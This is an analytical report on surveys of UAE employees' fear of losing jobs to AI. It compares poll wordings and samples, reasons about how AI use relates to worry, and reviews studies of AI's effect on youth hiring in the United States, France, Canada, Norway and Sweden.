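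| The National | August 2025 | about 200 professionals on LinkedIn | worry that AI will affect their job in future, but not right now | about 25% |
| BCG | 2026 | non-managerial office staff in four Gulf states | fear of losing their job to AI | 28% |
| Michael Page | October 2026 | UAE professionals | generative AI as a threat to long-term job security | 23% |
| Oliver Wyman | November 2026 | UAE employees | fear of losing their job because of AI | 67% |

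The 2023 poll is too old to describe opinion in late 2026, but its breakdown by age and nationality helps in judging the newer surveys. Of those under 25, 66% were worried, compared with 57% of those aged 25 to 44 and 43% of those aged 45 and over. Emiratis were more worried than Western expatriates, at 60% against 45%. If these gaps still hold, age alone can't explain the 44-point difference between the Michael Page and Oliver Wyman results, because a survey of only under-25s would come out just 23 points above a survey of only people aged 45 and over.

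The National's poll of its LinkedIn followers is the weakest of the five, more because of its answer options than its small size. LinkedIn polls normally offer up to four answers and let people choose only one, so someone who found AI both helpful and frightening would have had to pick between them. More than half of the 200 respondents said AI had made their job easier, and 7% said it had already replaced them. The 25% also leaves out anyone worried about the present, because that answer included the words "not right now". The poll therefore probably understates worry even among the people who took part.

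BCG's figure rests on a small sample. For *AI at Work* (2026), BCG surveyed 11,749 people in 14 markets, apparently including 355 in the Middle East (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar). If about a third of those 355 were non-managerial staff, as in the whole survey, the 28% is based on about 120 people and has a margin of error of about 8 points. BCG calls this group "frontline employees" but defines the term as white-collar staff with no managerial responsibilities, which excludes drivers and cleaners. Oliver Wyman's frontline employees may be office workers too, which would weaken one of the few signs that its survey included other kinds of workers.

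BCG's results swing widely from year to year. The share of Middle Eastern respondents who thought AI would eliminate their job fell from 60% in 2023 to 36% in 2024, according to Zawya. IT-Online, a South African technology site, reported that 63% feared being replaced in 2025. In 2026 the share was 28% for non-managerial staff and 29% for managers and leaders. Fear across a whole region is unlikely to change this much in three years without a memorable event. The swings are more likely to come from changes in the question, in the treatment of "don't know" answers or in the mix of countries. The four surveys are therefore of little use as a trend, even though they came from one firm under one title.

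### Nine days and 44 points

Michael Page launched its salary guide on 27 October 2026, and Oliver Wyman's figures appeared nine days later, on 5 November. News in between could not have tripled the number of workers who feared losing their jobs to AI. But the surveys were conducted further apart, because most of Oliver Wyman's answers date from 2025.

Counting mild and strong worry together could account for most of the difference. In the British survey, 42% of worried workers (16 of every 38) were very worried. If the UAE's 67% were split the same way, about 39% of employees would be somewhat worried and 28% very worried, which is close to Michael Page's 23%. Nobody has published the actual split, and UAE workers may not resemble British ones. But someone with a mild, occasional worry could easily say yes when asked if they are worried and no when asked if generative AI is a threat.

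Michael Page also asked workers for a judgement, whereas Oliver Wyman seems to have asked how they felt. Michael Page's wording mentions only generative AI, so a warehouse supervisor who is afraid of robots might not agree. The phrase "long-term" should raise agreement, since more can go wrong in twenty years than in one, which makes the low result a little more surprising.

Michael Page recruits professionals, and Pereira doesn't give the size of its sample or explain how it found respondents. If they came from its own contacts, they have skills that employers pay agencies to find. In the guide, 78% of them were open to changing roles, and 51% were more likely to consider leaving an employer that wanted them in the office more. People who can be choosy about office days are probably not typical of UAE employees, even salaried ones, and people who expect to find another job quickly have less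 to fear from losing their current one.

Different questions put to different people are a safer explanation for the gap between Oliver Wyman's 67% and Michael Page's 23% than a real fall in fear, though the effect of time is harder to assess. BCG's figure dropped similarly, from 63% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, perhaps because people grew used to the tools and found themselves still employed. If fear really did fall, Oliver Wyman's figure was already out of date when newspapers printed it. But the earlier swings in BCG's series make a real fall hard to believe, and AI became far more capable in 2026, which should have frightened at least some people.

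The choice of which results to publicise may also have widened the gap. A recruiter benefits from presenting professionals as confident and ready to change jobs, and a consultancy like Oliver Wyman from presenting workers as needing reassurance.

### Which foreign surveys match the 67%

Al Bayan, Abigael and Sirajlive all describe Oliver Wyman's 67% as a measure of worry about one's own job, but they probably all relied on one press release. Press releases can say "fear" where the questionnaire said "probably", as with BCG's 41%.

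If the newspapers are right, these are the closest and the most misleading comparisons:

| Pollster | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result | Same question as the 67%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMB | UK workers | worry that AI will take their job | 48% | very nearly |
| King's College London | UK workers | worry about AI replacing them in their own job | 38% | very nearly |
| BCG, 2026 | non-managerial office staff in the UK | fear of losing their job to AI | 49% | probably |
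| King's College London | UK workers | worry about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | no |
| FII Institute | public in the Middle East and North Africa | belief that AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 66% | no |

The UAE's 67% should be compared with the British 38%. Comparing it with the British 69% would mislead readers into thinking that workers in the two countries are equally afraid. The 38% rises to 45% among British graduates, who are a fairer comparison if Oliver Wyman's sample consists largely of office staff.

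GMB's figure of 48% covers only the UK. It is easy to mistake for a worldwide finding because TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* (2026) names no country in its headline and combines the figure with separate research on AI agents. BCG's survey from the same month covered many countries, but its similar figure of 49%, which appears in The People Space's *Workers think AI could do half their job by 2029*, describes only British office staff. The surveys by GMB, BCG and King's College London thus put worry about one's own job in Britain at between 38% and 49%. GMB's figure may be 10 points higher than that of King's College London partly because the union reached people with more reason than most to think about redundancy.

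Fear of losing a job to AI appears to be about 20 to 30 percentage points more common among UAE employees than among British workers. BCG's surveys, which use the same questions in every country in a given year, don't settle whether this is true. In 2025, BCG's figure was higher in the Middle East (63%) than worldwide (41%), but in 2026 it was lower in the Gulf (28%) than in Britain (49%). The Gulf figure's 8-point margin of error is too small to account for the 2026 difference.

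The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation known for its investment conference in Riyadh, asked instead whether people expected AI to create more quality jobs than it destroyed. The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa did. The FII Institute says an earlier edition of the annual survey covered more than 50,000 citizens in 24 countries, so the respondents are members of the public across a region that includes the UAE. In the United States, by contrast, 64% of people expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research.

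The findings that 66% were optimistic and 67% were fearful don't contradict each other. A bookkeeper in Abu Dhabi can believe that AI will create thousands of good jobs and that she won't get any of them. The combination is still odd because British workers worry more about jobs in general than about their own, and here the pattern seems reversed. The Gulf's governments have spent years presenting AI as a source of growth, and residents may accept that forecast for the country without feeling safe themselves. Some people in both surveys may also have simply agreed with whatever statement they were given, which was hopeful in one survey and gloomy in the other.

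## Whether people who use AI fear it more or less

The headline on Abigael's article links the November survey's two findings with the words "but they worry", which suggests that the workers who use AI are the same ones who fear it. If 85 of every 100 employees use AI at work and 67 fear losing their jobs to it, at least 52 must be in both groups.

### How far the two groups overlap

Of every 100 employees, 85 use AI and 67 worry about it. Only 15 don't use AI, so at least 52 of the 67 who worry must use it. All 67 could be users, so between 52% and 67% of employees both use AI and worry about it.

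The share of the 85 users who worry could be anywhere from 61% (52/85) to 79% (67/85). Among the 15 non-users, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Case | Worried users | Rate among users | Worried non-users | Rate among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 52 of 85 | 61% | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| No link between use and worry | 57 of 85 | 67% | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Largest overlap | 67 of 85 | 79% | 0 of 15 | 0% |

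Each of the three rows adds up to 67 worried employees. The two percentages would therefore be the same whether AI users were calmer than other people, more frightened or equally worried, so they can't show whether using AI raises or lowers fear.

The headline does get one thing right, because most users worry in every row. Their rate can't move far, since there are so few non-users to balance it. If u is the rate among users and v the rate among non-users, then

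0.85u + 0.15v = 0.67,

and raising v by 10 points lowers u by less than 2.

This assumes that both percentages describe the same employees. If Oliver Wyman asked about use in one round and fear in another, possibly nobody answered both questions. If it asked them together, a breakdown of fear by use would show which row is closest, but the newspapers didn't print one. Even that breakdown wouldn't explain why users and non-users differed.

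### Why use and fear might go together, or not

Shaer, Subramani and Salem suggest in *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees* that practised users might worry less about AI because they trust themselves to stay productive and relevant with the tools, or because they have stopped believing the hype. A survey of UAE employees by Workday, which sells software for managing staff, gives some reason to doubt the hype. Al Bayan's *75 % من موظفي الإمارات يعززون قراراتهم بفضل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the employees saved an average of 3.6 hours a week with AI but spent 3.4 hours clarifying, correcting or rewriting what it produced, a net gain of 12 minutes.

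Others expect people who use AI to fear it more. Lisa Lyons, a partner at the staffing and pensions consultancy Mercer, makes this case in Arabian Business' *Why UAE leaders must start having honest conversations about AI at work*. Lyons had assumed that familiarity with AI would make people comfortable, but concluded that it often does the opposite, which the article calls the "AI proximity paradox". *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis* describes how this might happen: employees watch a tool standardise or automate something they spent years learning and, especially when the tool works well, begin to doubt their own worth.

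Fear of AI could also lead people to use it. A translator who expects software to take her job may learn to use it so that she is the one her employer keeps. In the Workday survey, 73% of employees thought AI skills gave them an advantage in getting better jobs or pay, and 65% feared that the technology made them easier to replace, so at least 38% believed both. For these people, learning AI is a sensible response to the threat from it, so a pollster would find more fear among people who use AI even if using it had frightened nobody.

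A person's job may also influence both whether they use AI and whether they fear it, without either affecting the other. An accountant might have a chatbot on her office computer and have read that AI will soon do her work, while a bricklayer has no chatbot at work and little reason to think AI will soon do his. A survey of such workers would find that AI users worry more, though the difference comes from the kind of work they do.

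### Dubai's government staff

The best UAE evidence comes from Shaer and colleagues, who asked users and non-users the same question about jobs. They surveyed Dubai government employees online for eight months, starting in October 2023. Staff at 34 departments and agencies took part, and 1,531 people completed the survey. About 64% used generative AI at a beginner level or above.

The researchers asked how concerned people were that generative AI might replace or significantly alter human jobs in the near future:

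| Answer | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 15% | 17% |
| Somewhat concerned | 40% | 37% |
| Total | 55% | 54% |

If the split between users and non-users was the same among those who finished, about 980 users and 550 non-users answered. With groups of that size, chance could move the 1-point difference by about 5 points either way. A gap as large as the one in the top or bottom row of the earlier table would have shown clearly.

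Advanced and expert users were noticeably less concerned than other users. They made up about a quarter of all users, so the rate among beginners and intermediate users must have been somewhat above the overall 55%. For example, if 45% of the advanced group were concerned (an invented figure), the rate among the others would be about 58%, a little higher than among people who had never used the tools. This pattern would fit people who are alarmed at first and reassured with practice, but it would equally fit two different kinds of employee, with the more worried kind never becoming experts.

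Education makes the second reading quite plausible. Each further level of qualification went with a rise of 0.43 in a person's predicted level of AI skill, on a six-level scale from "unfamiliar" to "expert". More educated employees also worried less. A department head with a master's degree may be good with AI and calm about her job without either having caused the other.

The pattern was similar across types of job. Staff in customer service and administration were among the least experienced with AI, and they were also more likely than others to name employment as a concern. They had some reason to be concerned. *33% of Dubai government jobs at risk from AI* (Abdulla, 2025) reports that the same study estimated generative AI could take over more than 24% of clerical support workers' tasks, a higher share than for any other group. Among office staff, then, the people with the most to fear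 were using AI less, which is the reverse of the example of the accountant and the bricklayer.

Given their education and types of job, users should have been less worried than non-users, but the two groups worried equally. Using AI could raise worry by about as much as those differences lower it. But age, sex and many other factors could also be involved, and Shaer and colleagues did not publish a comparison of users and non-users with the same education and type of job.

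The question was about "human jobs" in general. When the researchers gave users a list of possible concerns, only about 23% chose the effect on employment. The survey is also old. Its questionnaire gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples of generative AI, and Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024. Someone who had only used a 2023 chatbot had seen much less to fear than a user in late 2026.

Kumar, in *Dubai*, reported that 94% of government employees were optimistic and that about 55% were concerned about displacement. The 55% describes only users, as TahawulTech correctly reported, but the error makes little difference because the figure for non-users was 54%. The 94% refers to the effect of generative AI on government operations. Among users, 51% expected operations to benefit significantly and 36% somewhat. Those add up to 87%, so the 94% may include people who were unsure or expected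 no effect. Even with 87%, at least 42% of users were both hopeful about what AI would do for the government and concerned about what it would do to jobs.

### Comparisons between countries

The figures in the Arabian Business article come from Mercer's *HR Technology's Impact on the Workforce*, whose first key finding is "Fear grows with familiarity". Mercer (2025) surveyed more than 8,500 full-time employees in ten countries between 17 and 31 March 2025. In the UAE, nearly 85% had used AI to help with their work, and 44% were hesitant to try new technology at work because they worried it would take over or alter their role.

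Mercer and Oliver Wyman both belong to Marsh McLennan, and Mercer published its 85% figure exactly a year before Oliver Wyman published the same figure. The match is probably a coincidence. Mercer surveyed an average of about 850 people per country, far fewer than Oliver Wyman surveyed in the UAE.

The 44% includes only workers whose worry makes them hesitant, not everyone who is worried. A translator who learns AI to keep her job would answer no, because her worry makes her keener to try new tools. If 85% of workers have used AI and 44% are hesitant for this reason, at least 29% of UAE workers are in both groups, or about a third of AI users. Using AI had not reassured these people enough to remove their hesitation.

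Mercer's evidence that familiarity with AI causes fear is a comparison of countries. The UAE had both the highest use and the most concern, while in some European countries use was lower and fewer than one worker in ten was concerned. Singapore doesn't fit this pattern. Its workers used AI more than those in most of the other countries but had relatively little fear of losing their jobs to technology, which Mercer attributes to the government's free training. If that's right, something other than use can determine how afraid a country's workers are. Ten countries are too few to separate its effect from the effect of use.

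Mercer also reports that, on average globally, this worry makes 53% of employees hesitant. The average can't be that high if the UAE is the most worried of the ten countries at 44%. The two figures must describe different questions or different groups of people, and Mercer doesn't explain which in its summary.

In Mercer's survey, 62% of executives and 59% of managers worried about technology reshaping their roles, compared with 48% of other professionals and 50% of hourly workers. Among Dubai's government staff, by contrast, people in senior positions worried less than others. Executives at private companies may have less protection than senior officials, or may have seen plans to cut staff.

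BCG's surveys show how quickly a pattern between countries can reverse. In 2025, BCG found that regular use was highest in India (92%) and the Middle East (87%), where fear was also greatest, which seems to support the idea that using AI makes people more afraid of it. A year later, Dayanand reports, 93% of non-managerial office staff in four Gulf states used AI at least several times a week. Use was therefore no lower than before, but fear had fallen to 28%. The earlier doubts about BCG's changing figures apply to both years, so neither year's results are strong evidence.

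In the 2026 study, 93% of workers used AI regularly and 28% feared for their jobs. Between 23% and 30% of regular users were therefore afraid, depending on how many of the other 7% were. Since 60% of all workers thought AI agents could soon do half their job, at least 32% must have believed this without fearing for their position. Seeing AI's limits can't explain their confidence. Perhaps they expect the other half of the job to be enough to keep them employed.

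BCG also found that 69% of the Gulf staff had enjoyed work more since adopting AI. Its slides show that it based its worldwide enjoyment figure on regular users alone, so people who tried AI and gave it up would not have lowered it. Enjoyment is a poor guide to how secure workers feel. The People Space reports that 70% of British users without managerial duties also enjoyed work more, but fear was 21 points higher in Britain than in the Gulf.

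### Users and non-users worldwide

The gap was much larger in BCG (2024), where 49% of regular users of generative AI believed their job might disappear within ten years, compared with 24% of non-users. BCG's slides also give a figure of 33% for people who used it at least monthly but not weekly. With 8,937 regular users and 1,812 non-users, chance could account for only about 2 points of the 25-point gap.

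Worry therefore rose with each step up in use, as it would if using AI alarmed people. But BCG combined workers from many countries, and that alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each of two countries. In one, 90% use AI, and 60% of both users and non-users worry. In the other, 50% use AI, and 30% of both groups worry. Pooling them gives 1,400 users, of whom 690 worry, and 600 non-users, of whom 210 worry. The pooled rates are 49% and 35%, a gap of 14 points, although users and non-users were equally worried within each country.

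BCG's results for the following year suggest that this problem occurs in practice, since India and the Middle East were high on both use and fear. Comparing users with non-users inside each country would remove the problem. Dubai's survey made this comparison for one employer in one city, and the gap was 1 point instead of 25.

The choice between these two surveys changes the rate of worry estimated from Oliver Wyman's figures more for non-users than for users. If UAE non-users worried half as often as users, roughly as in BCG's 2024 survey, the equation above gives 72% for users and 36% for non-users. If they worried equally often, as in Dubai, both rates are 67%.

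Trends over time have the same weakness as comparisons between countries. Mercer's *HR technology’s impact on the workforce 2026* (2026) reports that 71% of employees have used AI for their job, up from 39% in 2024. In a separate Mercer survey, covered in HRTech Cube's *Mercer Report*, concern about losing a job to AI rose from 28% to 40% over the same two years. Use and fear rose together, but AI also improved greatly in that time, and people who never used it still read about it.

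### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

Following the same people over time partly solves this problem, because a researcher can compare a worker's fears before and after she began using AI. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* (2026) cites one such study, in which Kim and Kim surveyed 402 Korean employees in three waves and found support for the idea that AI raises job insecurity. Measuring AI first and insecurity later makes it less likely that the fear came first, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause. For example, a company in financial trouble may bring in AI to save money, while its staff fear for their jobs because of the financial trouble.

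*The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity* (2026) describes earlier findings on this question as inconsistent. It suggests that AI may reduce insecurity by helping people innovate or increase it by replacing them. It also considers whether employees' confidence in their own abilities and their managers' style change the result. If they do, there may be no single effect, and the same chatbot could reassure a confident engineer with a good manager but unsettle a colleague who lacks both.

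Several studies report sizeable effects on closely related questions. Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development*, surveyed IT workers and found a correlation of 0.549 between how far their organisation had adopted generative AI and how concerned they were about job security. Adoption therefore statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in concern (0.549 squared). That is a strong link for survey research, though the results are preliminary.

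Bonin and colleagues' correlation is between job fears and the employer's use of AI. Since 97% of the workers used AI tools themselves, differences between users and non-users can hardly have produced it. Perhaps seeing management buy AI for the whole department frightens people more than using a chatbot themselves. Surveys of what employees do with AI, like Oliver Wyman's, could miss that entirely.

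*Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation* reports a path coefficient of 0.587 between anxiety about AI and job insecurity, so someone one standard deviation more anxious about AI than average would tend to score about 0.6 of a standard deviation higher on insecurity. The effect is large, but both scores measure attitudes, and a person who worries easily will score high on each. The coefficient also doesn't show how using AI affects either one.

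*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) offers little support for the idea that fear drives AI use. People who felt that AI threatened their professional identity tended to use it less persistently. A fear of dismissal might work differently, since a tool that hurts one's pride is easier to neglect than one the boss expects everybody to know. The study relied on self-reported use and does not establish the direction of cause. Using AI may make people notice that their work is changing, or the change may push them to use AI. The study recommends surveying workers before and after their employer introduces the tools.

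An experiment would give stronger evidence, and researchers have already run a suitable one. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month trial, with 7,137 office workers at a range of companies, of how AI affects the way people spend their working time. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft's Copilot inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Because the choice was random, education, seniority and existing fears should be about equal in the two groups. If everyone had also answered a question about job loss at the end, a difference of about 3 percentage points would have been detectable.

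Even with that question added, it would have measured only part of the effect. Workers without Copilot could still use ChatGPT, so the comparison was between people with more access to AI and people with less. They also worked at the same companies as those with Copilot and could see that their employers were adopting AI. If people fear AI because of their employers' plans, both groups would have become more afraid, and the difference between them would have been close to zero.

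### Pressure and growing jobs

Workers can feel pressure to use AI for reasons other than fear of dismissal. LinkedIn's survey of UAE professionals, covered by Communicate, found that 65% felt pushed to use AI in more advanced and creative ways, and 73% said learning AI skills was like having a second job. Nearly three quarters were putting their own time and resources into it. Some may be afraid of being replaced while others may just have an ambitious manager, and a survey that measures only AI use would not distinguish between them.

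Saving time with AI doesn't necessarily make the job smaller either. In late November 2026, TradeArabia's *86% of UAE workers report more job responsibilities despite AI* covered findings from TASC, a staffing company, that AI was helping employees save time but their responsibilities were expanding.

TASC's 86% figure can't show how much of the extra work came from AI, because there is no comparison between AI users and other employees. The headline rightly says "despite" rather than presenting the figure as an effect of AI. *Doing more for the same pay?*, by Gokulan, covers another study, in which 8 in 10 UAE professionals said that their jobs had grown. That study was about unpaid extra duties, long hours and burnout, which existed in UAE offices long before chatbots.

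A bigger job can make a worker feel safer or less safe. If AI speeds up her work on one set of accounts and she takes on a second, she may conclude that the company needs her more. She may also worry about her own job if the second set belonged to a colleague who left and was not replaced. According to the Workday report, 33% of organisations in the UAE use AI to take on more work without adding staff.

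## Whether AI is costing workers their jobs

AI may eliminate jobs without employers dismissing anyone, if they don't replace people who leave. The best studies from 2026 suggest that something like this is happening in the United States and France. Employers there have hired fewer young people for the jobs that AI does well, but they haven't dismissed more of the people already in them, and total employment has held up. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the UAE, so most of the evidence on whether the 67% are right to worry comes from abroad.

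### How AI changes the number of jobs

Suppose ten clerks at a Dubai insurer process 1,000 claims a week, and an AI system then takes over reading the documents and filling in the forms. Each clerk can now process 125 claims instead of 100. The number of clerks the insurer needs is

total claims / claims per clerk,

which comes to eight if the number of claims stays the same. If faster service brings in customers and claims rise to 1,250, the insurer needs all ten clerks, and at 1,500 it needs twelve.

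*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the same two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive, which may increase demand for labour. It can also create new tasks, such as investigating claims that the system wrongly rejected. Which effect is larger depends on how much more of the product customers want once it is cheaper or better, not on the technology itself.

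Even if the insurer needs only eight clerks, it may not have to dismiss anyone. If one clerk a year resigns or retires and isn't replaced, the team will be down to eight in two years. Two applicants, probably young, will miss out on jobs without ever knowing it. Economists count this as displacement too, but a survey of employees, such as Oliver Wyman's, can't detect it because the applicants aren't employees.

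### Why exposure is not displacement

Most research on AI and employment starts from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One widely used measure, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, counts a task in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need extra software to do so. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three count in full and four count as half, its exposure is 50%.

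That doesn't mean half the people in the occupation will lose their jobs. Before an employer can replace workers, it has to buy a system, connect it to the company's records and find that the results are worth the cost. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that customers pay for. The Dubai government study's figure for clerical tasks was an estimate of exposure, although the headline on Abdulla's article about the study described jobs as "at risk".

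Exposure does help researchers decide where to look for job losses. If AI is displacing workers, employment should weaken more in exposed occupations than in others. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes several prominent studies that make this comparison. The comparison's weakness is that exposed occupations differ from the rest in many other ways, since they tend to be well-paid office jobs that require a degree.

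### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, divided them into five groups and followed employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

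Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. It's easy to misread this as a 19% fall in young people's employment. Taking all jobs together, employment of this age group fell by only about 2%.

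Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers came from hiring, not from employers pushing them out of exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in those jobs as in the least exposed ones.

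Using records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no such decline in the second. This is the best reason to think that AI contributed to the result, because a general slump in office hiring probably wouldn't follow that division.

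Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates because American rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But many of the jobs most sensitive to interest rates are in industries such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for remote work reduced it to about 15.

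Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, and adding interest rates and remote work left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Education can't be the whole explanation, because exposed jobs also did worse in occupations with few graduates.

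The employment gap between young people in the jobs most and least exposed to AI also started to move before ChatGPT's release. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

The size of the effect may not apply to the whole United States. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The decline therefore looks real for office jobs, which are also the jobs Oliver Wyman's respondents most likely hold. It is still uncertain how much of the decline AI caused, and Brynjolfsson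 and colleagues do not claim to have measured it.

### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

In October 2026, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France. The researchers worked with France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they combined official records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs with a survey of firms' use of AI. To rank occupations by exposure, they had a language model rate tasks listed by the public employment service, taking into account expertise, physical presence and contact with people. Translators, journalists and financial analysts ranked among the most exposed.

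Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The article reports a loss of about 75,000 permanent hires a year. If that figure represents the whole 28% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if hiring had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed occupations.

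Departures of young people from exposed jobs also fell. The number of permanent contracts that ended dropped by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed occupations. With these changes, a hypothetical group of 100 employees that used to gain and lose 20 people a year would gain 14.4 and lose 15.4. It would shrink by only one person a year, but it would have 28% fewer openings.

This helps explain why total employment at firms that use AI intensively, according to the summary of Banque de France's *Generative AI*, did "not differ significantly" from that at other firms. It also makes the cause harder to establish. Employers may be hiring less because AI does the work, or because nervous employees are staying in their jobs and leaving fewer vacancies. Both could be true, and employees could be staying partly because they fear AI.

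### Canada and Norway

Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion in November 2026. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Canadian employers were hiring fewer young people, but they were also hiring fewer for jobs with little exposure to AI.

An earlier study from the same agency, Mehdi and Frenette's (2026) *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, similarly found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. Growth was weaker among people under 30 and those without a degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. AI is unlikely to have caused the weaker growth among people without a degree, since it mostly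 affects jobs that graduates do.

There are exceptions. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI saw no change in their number of employees, but that hiring fell sharply for jobs that involve a lot of coding. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work than before, while people continued to leave or lose such jobs at about the same rate as elsewhere. The bank's comparison goes back to 2019, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT.

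Norway should be one of the first places to show an effect, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, against an EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there used three methods to compare young people in more and less exposed occupations, before and after AI became widely available. They found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. In the United States, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the steepest decline among exposed young workers in the states where people used Claude most. High use of AI therefore doesn't lead to the same result everywhere, so the UAE's even higher use doesn't by itself show whether AI is costing workers there their jobs.

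### Why the results differ

| Country and source | Groups compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ages 22 to 25, more and less exposed jobs | number employed | −11% and +10% |
| France, Bergeaud and colleagues | ages 21 to 29, most and least exposed jobs | permanent hires | −28% and −7.5% |
| France, Banque de France | firms with intensive AI use and other firms | total employees | no significant difference |
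| Canada, Statistics Canada | young people, more and less exposed jobs | hiring | fell in both |
| Norway, Norwegian SciTech News | young workers, more and less exposed jobs | position before and after AI spread | no particular vulnerability |

The American and French gaps are both about 21 percentage points, but the American figure measures the number of people in work, while the French one measures the number hired in a period. If hires fell by 28% and departures didn't change, the imaginary group of 100 would shrink by fewer than six people in the first year, so the American decline is the larger of the two.

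Canada's economy complicates the comparison there. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment and that the problem was concentrated among teenagers. More than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers tend to work in shops and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low. If a weak economy cuts hiring in those businesses, hiring will look as weak in less exposed jobs as in exposed ones, even if AI has reduced the hiring of graduates. Signal49 says Canada's other difficulties include trade disputes and low consumer confidence.

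Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), a Swedish study, separates the effects of AI from those of the economy more clearly. It attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but reports that in fields related to AI, young people were finding it harder to get work while employment of older workers rose. So a general downturn and a shift away from young applicants can happen at the same time, and totals alone would show only the downturn.

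None of these studies found widespread dismissals, but they differ on whether young people's prospects have worsened more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs. The American and French results are the strongest evidence on that question because they come from very large sets of payroll and official records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports similar effects on hiring in other American and British research.

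### What UAE employment figures can reveal

MoHRE reported that the UAE's private-sector workforce grew by about 12% in 2024. Growth that fast rules out mass displacement then, but not the pattern found in the United States. If a quarter of workers were in jobs exposed to AI, and employment in those jobs grew by 6% while employment in the rest grew by 14%, total growth would still be 12%.

The ministry's totals also miss some of the most exposed workers, because companies in many free zones, which are business districts with their own rules, register staff separately. One of these zones is Dubai's financial district, which employs analysts, lawyers and compliance officers.

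Unemployment figures are even less useful. Most foreigners who lose a job in the UAE and can't find another eventually have to leave, which removes them from the statistics. Slower hiring is even harder to see. A bank in Abu Dhabi recruits many of its junior staff from abroad, so the person it doesn't hire may be an accountant in Kochi or Manila, whom no UAE agency counts. When an American bank hires fewer graduates, those it turns away remain in the United States and can show up as unemployed.

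MoHRE could probably learn more than American researchers can. It issues work permits, so its records should show when people start and leave jobs, along with their occupation and age. Matching those records to how exposed each occupation is to AI would allow a study similar to the Stanford one for a large part of the workforce.

For now, job advertisements are the main substitute. PwC's AI Jobs Barometer, which has a UAE edition, uses them to track demand by occupation and skill. In the 2025 global edition, openings grew by 38% between 2019 and 2024 in more exposed occupations and by 65% in less exposed ones. PwC presented this as good news because both numbers are positive. By the Stanford calculation, though, openings in more exposed occupations were 16% lower than if they had grown as fast as those in less exposed ones (1.38/1.65 = 0.84). The period starts three years before ChatGPT,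 so AI can't have caused all of the difference.

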